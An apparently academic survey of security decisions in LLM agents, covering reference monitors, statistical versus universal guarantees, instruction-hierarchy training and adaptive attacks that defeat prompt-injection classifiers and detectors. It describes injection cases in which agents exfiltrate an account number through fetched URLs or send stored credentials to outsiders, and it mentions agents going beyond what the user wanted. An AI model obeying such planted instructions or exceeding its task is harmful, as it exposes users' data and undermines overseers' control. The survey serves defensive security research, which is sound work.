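# Enforcement points and guarantees for security decisions in LLM-based systems

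## Security decisions and what a guarantee about them claims

Software built on large language models (LLMs) now reads its users' mail, opens web pages, edits files and makes payments. The same action can be right for one request and harmful for another, so some part of the system has to decide whether to allow it. A *policy* is the rule that separates permitted actions and disclosures from forbidden ones, and a *security decision* is the choice to allow or refuse an action or disclosure that the policy covers. Conventional programs make these decisions in code that a reviewer can read. LLM-based systems often leave some of them to the model, which makes them while interpreting text, and this changes what anyone can guarantee about the outcome.

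### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The text it works from is its *context*: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the system has retrieved since. The model only produces text, so to act it needs a program around it, the runtime, which gives it a list of *tools*, such as a function that searches a mailbox or fetches a web page. A *tool call* is a request by the model that software act for it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, the runtime executes it, and the result goes back into the context, repeating until the task ends. A system that runs this loop is an *agent*.

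The user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text in the same context. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) contrasts LLM-based systems with older ones, in which isolated programs exchange typed, structured messages that a fixed rule can check. Checking the meaning of ordinary prose requires another language model, which an attacker can also mislead.

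Forbidding agents to take instructions from what they read would not work either. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent can learn to use a tool only if the tool's documentation changes its behaviour. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

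### An assistant that summarises an email

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. Alice asks her assistant to summarise an email. The assistant looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool, Fetch, that retrieves web pages. The email comes from an attacker and includes an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number added to the end of the URL. If the model follows the instruction, the request itself sends the number to the attacker's server, so the attacker needs no reply.

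Dongol's summariser has only Fetch and the inbox. Everyday assistants can usually send mail as well, so suppose Alice's also has a Send tool, as other agents in the same paper do. The account number could then leak in two obvious ways, through Fetch or through Send.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar attack on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that began with a hidden prompt in a message. When the user asked for a summary, the prompt directed Copilot to find sensitive information, encode it and place it inside a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data left through the summary itself, a route that is easy to overlook when listing dangerous tools.

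With only a model and a runtime in place, and no added defence, the decisions in Alice's task fall out roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which tools the assistant holds | The developer or operator, at set-up |
| Whether it may read the account number | The runtime, through access that Alice granted earlier |
| Whether it may open this email | The runtime, on the strength of Alice's request |
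| Whether a sentence in the email counts as an instruction | The model |
| Whether to fetch a page, and at which address | The model; the runtime executes any call to a listed tool |
| Whether to send mail, to whom and with what text | The model; the runtime again executes the call |
| Whether the account number may leave the system | Nobody separately: it follows from the choices about fetching and sending |
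| What the summary may contain, links and images included | The model writes it, and Alice's screen displays it |

The fetching and sending depend on whether the model treats a sentence as an instruction, although that decision does not itself allow or refuse anything. The model makes all of these choices in one pass over the text. Displaying the summary also matters because, as Dongol explains, if showing a reply makes the user's software load a remote image, the attacker can observe that request too.

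### Policy, decision point, enforcement point

Alice's policy might be that only Alice may receive the account number and that a request for a summary does not give permission to fetch or send. The *decision point* is the component that decides whether an action complies with the policy. The *enforcement point* is the component that an action must pass through to take effect, and it can block the action. In the undefended assistant, the model is the decision point. The runtime could serve as the enforcement point because every call goes through it, but it executes every call it receives.

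Dongol's formal model separates making a decision from enforcing it. A decision function takes the current state, the tool and the arguments, and returns "allowed" or "denied" together with a new state. Separate rules then carry out an allowed call or drop a denied one. In the simplest case, the state is the set *C* of tools that the agent currently holds, and a request for tool *t* succeeds exactly when *t* ∈ *C*. In the repaired version of the example, reading the untrusted email removes Fetch from *C*, so the LLM may still attempt the injected call, but the rules drop it. For Alice's assistant, the same step would also have to remove Send, or the attacker could ask the assistant to send an email instead.

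That repair doesn't interfere with Alice's task because a summary requires neither tool. If she had asked for a reply to the email, removing Send would have kept the system from completing the task. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes. It must be measured separately from security because a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure under Dongol's criterion.

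Checks also differ in what they examine. A *guard* examines text, such as a prompt or an output, before anything uses it. On Alice's assistant, a guard would look for hidden instructions in the email. A *monitor* examines actions as the agent attempts them and can stop them. On the same assistant, it would examine the request to fetch a page, but to apply Alice's policy in full it would also have to determine whether the digits in a web address are her account number. A *provenance label*, which is a tag recording where a value came from and who may receive it, can provide that information.

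*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) divides the work further for checks that read a model's internal computation. One component supplies evidence, a policy decides what the evidence allows, and a shared path handles mediation for all the checks. The design borrows from Linux Security Modules, a framework that places hooks in the Linux kernel just before each access to an object such as a file. The paper concedes that the two designs are only partly alike. A kernel hook runs because it lies on the code path it guards, and software that serves a language model does not inherit the kernel's isolation or resistance to tampering.

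### Implicit, probabilistic and distributed decisions

A decision is *implicit* when no component issues a verdict and the outcome depends on how the model interprets its context. For example, Alice's assistant reads "fetch this page" and either fetches it or carries on summarising. Adding "never reveal the account number" to the assistant's standing instructions leaves the decision implicit, because the model still interprets that sentence along with the rest of its context.

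A decision is *probabilistic* when a component issues a verdict but errs at some rate. Suppose a classifier scores each incoming email for hidden instructions and blocks those that score above a threshold. Operators can log its verdicts and count its mistakes. But an attacker's email gets through whenever it scores below the threshold, and the attacker can try to word it so that it does.

A decision is *distributed* when several components each settle part of it and none is responsible for the whole. Suppose Alice approves an outgoing message to her accountant, and the approval service records that she approved one use of Send. The mail service later checks that an approval exists. If neither the approval record nor the mail service's check fixes the recipient, an attacker who can alter the request between the two checks can redirect the message, and both checks will still pass. *CONTINUITY*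 (2026) states a general theorem that when a security-critical field affects the outcome but admission and the final check do not jointly bind it, an adversary who controls the representation between them can substitute another value.

A single product can contain all of these. For example, the classifier may scan Alice's email before a model reads it and makes an implicit decision, and an approval screen may follow.

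### The attacker

The attacker in Alice's case controls some of the content that the agent reads and knows how the defence works, but cannot change the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the enforcement code. Dongol adds that the attacker cannot write to trusted inputs. This assumption takes some care to meet in practice, because a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source. In this example, the attacker sees the requests that arrive at their server and any mail sent there. An attacker who can also time the assistant's replies or read its refusal messages may learn more.

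Security analysis has long assumed that the attacker knows the defence. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism should not depend on potential attackers' ignorance of it, and that secrecy is unrealistic for any widely distributed system. The mechanism can still rely on secret keys and passwords, which are easier to protect and replace. An *adaptive attack* is one designed or optimised with knowledge of the defence it faces.

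### Three claims that all sound like guarantees

Vendors and researchers use "secure against prompt injection" for claims of quite different strength.

The weakest guarantee is a *measured rate on a test set*. A tester runs a fixed collection of attacks and reports the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate describes only those attacks. It helps testers compare versions of a product and find faults, but Dongol notes that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds, and cites work in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences.

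Anderson (1972) raised the same objection in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into military computers. A team that succeeded had found a flaw, but if one ever failed, the only conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder give the underlying reason, which is that security requires the absence of every unauthorised use, and ordinary use does not exercise the improper paths where the flaws lie.

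A *statistical bound for a stated distribution* is a theorem that also covers untested inputs, as long as they come from that distribution. Suppose a tester draws *n* emails independently from a distribution *D*, say the mail that a company received last year, and the classifier makes no mistakes. If its true error probability on *D* were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 emails without an error, the tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the classifier errs on no more than about one email in a thousand from *D*.

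The attacker's email is not drawn from *D*. A bound on the average error over *D* does not limit the error on the worst input. If only one email in a billion defeats the classifier, and the attacker can find it, the attacker will send that one, and the bound will still be true but won't apply to it. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about training a model never to do something, where the assurance holds with some probability that depends on the inputs and the surrounding context.

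The strongest claim is a *universal statement* that for every input *x* and every model behaviour *M*, the actions that take effect satisfy the policy. David and colleagues prove such a statement for agents that test websites for weaknesses. In their example, the operator permits at most 10,000 web requests, of only two kinds and only to the client's own subdomains. A page on the client's site contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to an outside address. If the agent tries to do so, the monitor denies the request because the address is out of scope. The theorem does not assume that the model behaves well, so it covers a model with a backdoor as well as one under prompt injection. Such a proof is possible because it depends only on the attempted actions, not on the text or weights behind them.

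Of these claims, only the universal one holds when an attacker chooses the input, and only if its assumptions are met. David and colleagues' theorem assumes that every relevant effect reaches the monitor before execution, that the monitor receives a correct description of it, and that a denied effect stays denied. They promise only best-effort checks on the contents of a permitted request, and their theorem does not cover data hidden in those contents.

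A guarantee about "every model behaviour" can also be narrower than it sounds. Dongol's central theorem covers injections that trigger a single call, by a model that obeys them on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover a model that inspects a secret to decide when to obey, but it still covers far more behaviours than any test set.

A security guarantee can allow some chance of failure. The main safety theorem in *CONTINUITY* assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, though an attacker could in principle forge one by luck. The odds of that depend on a secret key the attacker cannot see, whereas the odds of fooling a classifier depend on the wording of an email, which the attacker chooses.

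### The reference monitor and what it must rest on

The idea of forcing every action through one check comes from the same Air Force study. Users with different security clearances had to share a computer, and some could write their own programs, so Anderson's panel assumed that one of those users was hostile. The panel proposed the reference monitor, which enforces the authorised relationships between subjects (users and programs) and objects (files, devices and other programs). The report illustrates these relationships with a table from Graham and Denning, in which each row is a subject, each column is an object, and each cell lists the permitted operations.

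A *reference monitor*, in the sense still used, is a monitor that is always invoked, cannot be tampered with and is small enough to verify. The report tested a contemporary machine, the Honeywell 635, against these conditions. The machine had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of its operating system, GCOS III, ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the check would have met that condition, but the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

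Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience of this kind into eight design principles, which they offered as warnings more than as rules. They called *complete mediation* the primary underpinning of protection. It requires every covered action to pass the check. Alice's assistant would violate it if Fetch went through a monitor but a built-in browser did not. Least privilege gives a program only the rights its job needs, so a summariser would not have had the Fetch tool. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it, because people soon notice when access is wrongly refused, but access wrongly granted can go unnoticed. Economy of mechanism keeps the check simple enough to inspect line by line. The others are open design, separation of privilege (requiring two keys where one might do), least common mechanism (sharing as little machinery between users as possible) and psychological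 acceptability (making the system easy to use correctly).

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this vocabulary to current products and argues that every credible action-level defence is a reference monitor at the tool boundary. This is a judgement about design, but it is useful for diagnosis. The paper classes a side channel as incomplete mediation, and warns that when a language model writes the policy, it is harder to meet the requirement that someone can verify the check.

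The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means that the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it deserves the trust. Anderson listed dependencies outside the monitor, including user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. For Alice's assistant with a monitor, the base includes the monitor, the runtime, the tools' code and the policy. *AgentKernel* (2026) defines the base the same way and treats the agent, its model and its application code as untrusted computation for the rest of the system to contain.

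Without the monitor, the model is part of the trusted computing base, so any guarantee about the account number requires proving how the model will respond to every possible email. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it challenging, and perhaps impossible, to build provable defences on such a base.

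## Decisions left to the model's reading of its instructions

Without a monitor, the developer of Alice's assistant can put a rule in the *system prompt*, the model's standing instructions, such as "Never send the user's account number to anyone else." The developer can also rely on training that rewarded the model for ignoring instructions in emails. Either way, the decision is implicit. The rule and the training only influence which tokens the model produces next, and the outcome becomes visible when those tokens do or don't form a call to Fetch.

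### No rule to inspect

In Dongol's formal model, a reviewer can identify the test that decides a call, the predicate *t* ∈ *C*, which takes two inputs and returns yes or no. The prompt-only assistant has no separate test, so the decision depends on the whole model, which maps every possible context to probabilities for the next token.

A rule that depends on the model's reading of its instructions can't be checked in the usual ways. A specification would have to state which continuations comply in every context. An English instruction not to share Alice's details with anyone else doesn't settle whether the last four digits of a number count, or whether her accountant is "anyone else" if she asked for the message. Exhaustive testing is impossible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different 200-token emails. A proof would need a tractable account of how billions of weights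 determine the model's behavior across all of them. Christodorescu and colleagues add that models compute in continuous spaces, where attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. They compare this to memory protection that relies on a no-execute bit, the hardware flag that stops a processor from running data as code, when the bit works only with some probability.

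Inside the model, the mixing begins at the first step. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The word "fetch" gets the same vector whether the developer, Alice or the attacker wrote it. Later layers combine vectors through attention, in which each position takes a weighted sum over the positions it can see. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum in two:

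Σ αⱼ*v*ⱼ (trusted positions) + Σ αⱼ*v*ⱼ (untrusted positions)

Here *v*ⱼ is the information from position *j* and αⱼ is its weight. The model combines both parts into one vector and computes its next action from that vector. Training can teach the model to give the attacker's words little influence, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that it will.

Pant and colleagues try to turn this into an impossibility theorem. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the best possible guess about which one produced a representation *Z* is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of *Z*, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Perfect recognition therefore requires no overlap. They add that finite training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the infinitely many ways to encode the same content, and conclude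 that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect control.

Pant and colleagues' argument is weaker than their abstract suggests. The overlap follows from the shared vocabulary for bare token vectors, but they assume it for later representations, which also carry context. The property they analyse is also an odd proxy for resistance to injection. It requires refusals and tool permissions to depend on the meaning of untrusted text, not its encoding, so a model that obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. Their exemptions are more useful. The theorem does not apply where an external policy engine decides on tool calls, or where the architecture prevents untrusted positions from affecting control.

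### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the standard database language, the visitor can type a quotation mark followed by more SQL, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the query with a placeholder, such as `WHERE name = ?`, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The program then sends the visitor's input, which can only fill the placeholder, whatever characters it contains, so nobody has to recognise malicious input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (where a web page runs a visitor's text as code), and observes that structural fixes, rather than better detection, contained the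 older attacks.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because SQL has a grammar that separates values from commands, and because the database can store or compare a value without interpreting it. An email has no such grammar, and a sentence like "The invoice needs paying by Friday" can be information to one reader and an instruction to another. An assistant also can't summarise the email without letting its meaning affect the output.

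Developers often put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker can type the same markers, and even if the runtime removes the forged ones, the real ones are still tokens that the model has to interpret. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

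### Measuring the separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for how well models keep instructions and data apart. It treats a model *g* as a function of two arguments, the instructions *s* and the data *d*, and adds a small extra task *x*, the probe, to one or the other. The separation score is the average difference between *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*), where the probe is an instruction, and *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), where it is data. A model that just joins its two inputs behaves the same way in both cases and scores zero.

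The score is estimated by checking the model's answers for a telltale word. One test asks the model to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage also contains a request for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe. The estimated score is the share of probes that a model leaves alone when they appear as data, out of those it carries out when they appear as instructions. Across 9,160 such cases and nine models, scores without any mitigation ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. The averages for the seven open models show the drawbacks of the attempted mitigations.

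| Remedy | Separation | Probes carried out when they were instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuned Llama-2 separated instructions from data well largely because it followed fewer instructions overall, as the share of legitimate probes it carried out fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the clearest exceptions to this trade-off between separation and utility. A well-chosen prompt raised separation from 56.6% to 89.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 20.8% to 95.3% for GPT-4, and utility rose for both. However, GPT-4 had helped to write the dataset, which may have inflated its score, and it still carried out hundreds of probes that the prompt had told it to treat as data. All these models are now old and the probes were not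 attacks, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

A successor paper, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), changed the architecture instead. The surrounding software labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so "fetch" in an email has a different vector from "fetch" in a request. After ordinary instruction training, separation was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in standard models trained the same way, with little change in utility. Attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

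One of their results bears on the impossibility argument. In the modified Llama 3.1 8B, a simple linear classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer. Yet 41.3% of the attacks in one test still succeeded against that model, compared with 43.3% for the standard version. The model contained information about where the text came from but often did not use it. The tests covered small models without safety training in single exchanges, so larger models may use this information better.

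### Ranking instructions by source

Commercial developers have mostly relied on training. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the current version, which places the application developer between system and user. The rule starts with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and narrows it rank by rank. At each rank *i*, *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, where *C*ᵢ is the set of responses acceptable at rank *i*. If that intersection is empty, *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ instead, and the model ignores the conflicting instruction.

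The rule has a gap in Alice's case. She asks for a summary, and the email contains an instruction to make a web request. The assistant can do both, so the intersection isn't empty and the rule, read literally, allows the assistant to follow the email. The rule protects her only if a higher-priority instruction already excludes the request. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter reading, in which tool output supplies information but has no authority to give instructions. Under that reading, an unrequested action is a violation even when the assistant can still complete the original task.

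Training does improve measured robustness. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, against an attacking model that kept revising its messages. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the trained model resisted every attack in a fixed internal set of prompt injections. On a different set of tasks, the success rate of paid human attackers who could refine their attempts fell from 36.2% to 11.7%.

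Other models vary widely. McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security vendor HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, models followed the higher-ranked instruction 84.6% of the time when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% of the time when tool output tried to redirect the user's task. Models that did well on one kind of conflict tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.83), but a high score on system-prompt conflicts does not guarantee a high score on tool-output conflicts. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first kind and 61.2% on the second. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on tool-output conflicts, which is the best evidence here that a trained model can respect the ranking. The tests used fixed templates, though, and did not adapt to the model. Adding a detailed warning about injections to the system prompt raised the average from 63.4%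 to 76.2%, but did almost nothing for Qwen 3 235B, which stayed near 5%.

A model can rank its instructions correctly and still not act on that ranking. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and describes a "response realization failure", in which the model identifies the right instruction in its reasoning but does not follow it in the final response or tool call. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) tested six models on conflicts between whole tasks. Before further training, they produced exactly the response that the system's task required in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. Among answers that matched neither task, realization failures were the largest group for eight of the nine models analysed. An auditor can therefore find that a model correctly concluded in its reasoning that a call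 was forbidden, then made the call anyway. The conclusion is only text in the context, and no component stops a call that contradicts it.

### A malicious prompt from a trusted user

All of these methods assume that the user's own words can be trusted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which that assumption failed. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help, and persuaded the employee to start Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a ready-made prompt. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

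Anthropic's model-level defences are designed to detect behaviour that departs from what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so there was no departure for a classifier to detect. Better separation of instructions from data would not have helped either, because Zverev and colleagues' test counts carrying out a task that appears among the instructions as correct behaviour. In the hierarchy, the request had the user's rank, so the lower rank of tool output was irrelevant. The pasted text differed from what the employee wanted, but the model had access only to that text. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

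The company concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request whatever its motive and by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. Since this was one prompt at one company, the rate of 24 in 25 is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. The explanation also applies to any defence that infers permission from the user's words. When staff later shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack, someone pointed out that other agents read those channels, so what had been a user's instruction was now data that other models would read.

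### The case for letting the model judge

A strict boundary would also block much of what people want from an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of an issue in a software project. The agent reads the issue, finds that it depends on another, and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary, and the agent changed its plan because of what it read. Users give incomplete requests and expect the agent to fill them in from what it finds. *Confused ChatGPT* makes a similar observation about third-party apps inside ChatGPT, which share one untagged context with the user and with each other. This lets a user find a flight with one app and add the departure to another app's calendar, but it also lets text from one app influence what the model does with another.

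Some policies, such as "Do not disparage competitors", have no obvious equivalent in code because applying them requires interpreting text. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, average compliance with system-prompt rules of this kind, covering topic and stance, was 93.8%, the highest of any category. A ban on all tool calls, which a runtime could enforce by disabling them, held in only 53.2% of cases.

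Making the model stricter can also make it less helpful. When Guo and colleagues left out the training examples that penalise needless refusals, safety rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

This is a good argument for letting the model choose what to attempt, but it doesn't follow that the model should also decide what takes effect. The runtime can block an assistant from using the Fetch tool even if the assistant understands Alice's email perfectly well. Cases where permission itself depends on context are harder. It may be impossible to write a rule in advance that settles whether Alice would want a particular reply sent to a particular stranger. If the model decides, the system gains flexibility but loses the guarantee for that action.

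### What developers promise for the model layer

The companies that train the models do not claim that this layer can guarantee security. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic writes that training, system prompts and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do but do not limit what it is capable of doing. It expects protection at this layer never to be completely effective, and says that it therefore "can't stand alone". These statements are more credible because both companies sell the models and would gain from a stronger claim. Both still treat the model layer as useful. Guo and colleagues present hierarchy training as a powerful way to improve safety and security together, and Anthropic relies on the model layer where controls on the environment are unavailable.

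Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS security specialists go further in their guidance for companies that deploy agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports their position as "The model is never the control." Their example is an agent whose system prompt tells it to show users only the records they are allowed to see. Someone can talk the agent out of that rule. They would have the retrieval software apply the user's existing permissions, so that a forbidden record never enters the context and the model cannot disclose it.

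## Error rates of model-based checks under adaptive attack

The AWS group's advice is easy to follow when a file permission already determines what a user may see. Where no such rule exists, developers often add another model to check the first. On Alice's assistant, this could be a classifier that scores each email for hidden instructions, or a *judge model*, a language model that reads the proposed call to Fetch and assesses whether Alice would want it. Trained refusals are similar, because a model trained to ignore injected instructions is checking its own input. Testers can measure an error rate for all these checks, but an attacker can change that rate by choosing the check's input.

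A check can miss an attack or block something harmless. A classifier with a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless emails. Because attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can block many more harmless emails than attacks. For example, if one email in 10,000 is an attack, a classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails will block about 100 harmless emails for every attack it catches.

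Some checks in commercial use miss far more than 1% of what they are meant to catch. Claude Code's auto mode, which automates many of the user's approvals, catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they take effect. In these cases the agent goes too far on its own, and nobody is trying to get past the check.

### Why a deterministic model still has no worst-case bound

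Model-based checks can make errors even without random sampling, although these errors are often blamed on chance. The software around a model normally draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same context produces the same verdict every time, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs.

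A judge model at temperature zero is therefore a fixed function from texts to verdicts. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the verdict on email *x* is wrong and 0 otherwise. As with the classifier earlier, testing estimates the average of *e*(*x*), while the attacker looks for its maximum, which is 1 if the verdict on even one email is wrong. Setting the temperature to zero puts no limit on this maximum, and it can even help the attacker, because an email that works once will work every time it appears in the same context.

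With random sampling, *e*(*x*) becomes a probability, and a carefully chosen input can push it close to 1. The phishing prompt in Anthropic's internal exercise led to theft in 24 of 25 runs and failed once by chance.

A randomized check can also have a firm guarantee. Cryptographic software finds prime numbers with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random values to look for evidence that a number is not prime. For every odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible values fail to provide that evidence, so 20 independent rounds all fail with probability at most 4⁻²⁰. This bound holds even if an adversary chose the number, provided that the software draws its values afterwards. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for a large language model that judges arbitrary emails.

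### What zero failures can show

The limit of about 3/*n* from the earlier example of 3,000 emails is called the *rule of three*. It helps readers interpret the claims of perfect results that developers now publish.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes how the company tested the model. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied prompt injections for 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. No attempt succeeded with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal.

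The rule gives an upper limit of about 2.3% for 129 scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the limit to 0.23%, but the ten attempts in each environment share the same page, task and tools, so they are not independent. The 2.3% limit also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the product will face, but Anthropic curated them, and attackers can write new attacks aimed at auto mode.

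A model's vulnerability to attack can differ greatly between settings. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. The coding result, though accurate, would have been a poor guide to the model's security in other settings.

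### Eight defences and an attacker with the weights

Adaptive attacks can substantially raise a check's error rate. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in one tool's output to make the agent misuse another tool. Half the cases involved direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and half involved stealing data.

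Three of the defences were detectors: a fine-tuned classifier, a language model that answered yes or no, and a filter for text with high *perplexity*, to which a language model assigns low probability. Another four changed the input by adding a warning, putting delimiters around the tool's output, repeating the user's request after it, or paraphrasing the untrusted text. The last was further training on examples in which the model had resisted an attack.

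The attacker had the weights of both the agent and the defence, and could therefore calculate how changes to a planted string would affect the output. To evade a detector at the same time, the search minimised a combined loss,

α*L*(attack) + (1 − α)*L*(detection)

where *L*(attack) is low when the agent makes the attacker's call, *L*(detection) is low when the detector accepts the text, and α sets the balance between them. A detector adds a term to the attacker's optimisation problem, which the same search method can handle.

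Without a defence, the benchmark's original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against an agent built on Vicuna-7B and in 9% against one built on Llama 3 8B. Most defences lowered these figures, in the best case from 56% to 12%. Once the attacker adapted, the success rate rose above 50% for every defence tested on either agent. The fine-tuned classifier detected 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent.

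Both models are small and old, and outsiders don't usually have a commercial model's weights, so the 50% figure does not predict results for current products. Zhan and colleagues also did not measure how much the defences interfered with ordinary use. The fall from 61% to 1% matters more than the absolute success rates because the classifier had not changed.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

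Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, mostly without using model weights. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper also appeared at USENIX Security 2026. The team studied twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Ten targeted prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, targeted *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make a model produce content its developer forbids.

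All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose some text, score its effect on the defended system, then keep and revise the promising candidates. They ran the loop in four ways.

- Gradient methods use the weights to calculate which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable for language models and used them only against RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. After many such sessions, training updates the attacking model's own weights.
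- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts while another model scores the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
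| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds automatically optimised text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions placed in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model against injections, tested here as an agent | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
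| PromptGuard | Same approach, different training | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier trained to raise fewer false alarms | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a detector model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

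The four classifier tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and the MELON tests used Llama 3.3 70B. The rows come from different benchmarks and shouldn't be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues warn.

MELON's paper calls it a "provable defense" in the title. The design relies on injected calls appearing in both runs, but the search found texts that triggered the malicious call only in the real run. It first found them by chance, without any information about the defence. Once the attacking model had MELON's description, it searched for such texts specifically.

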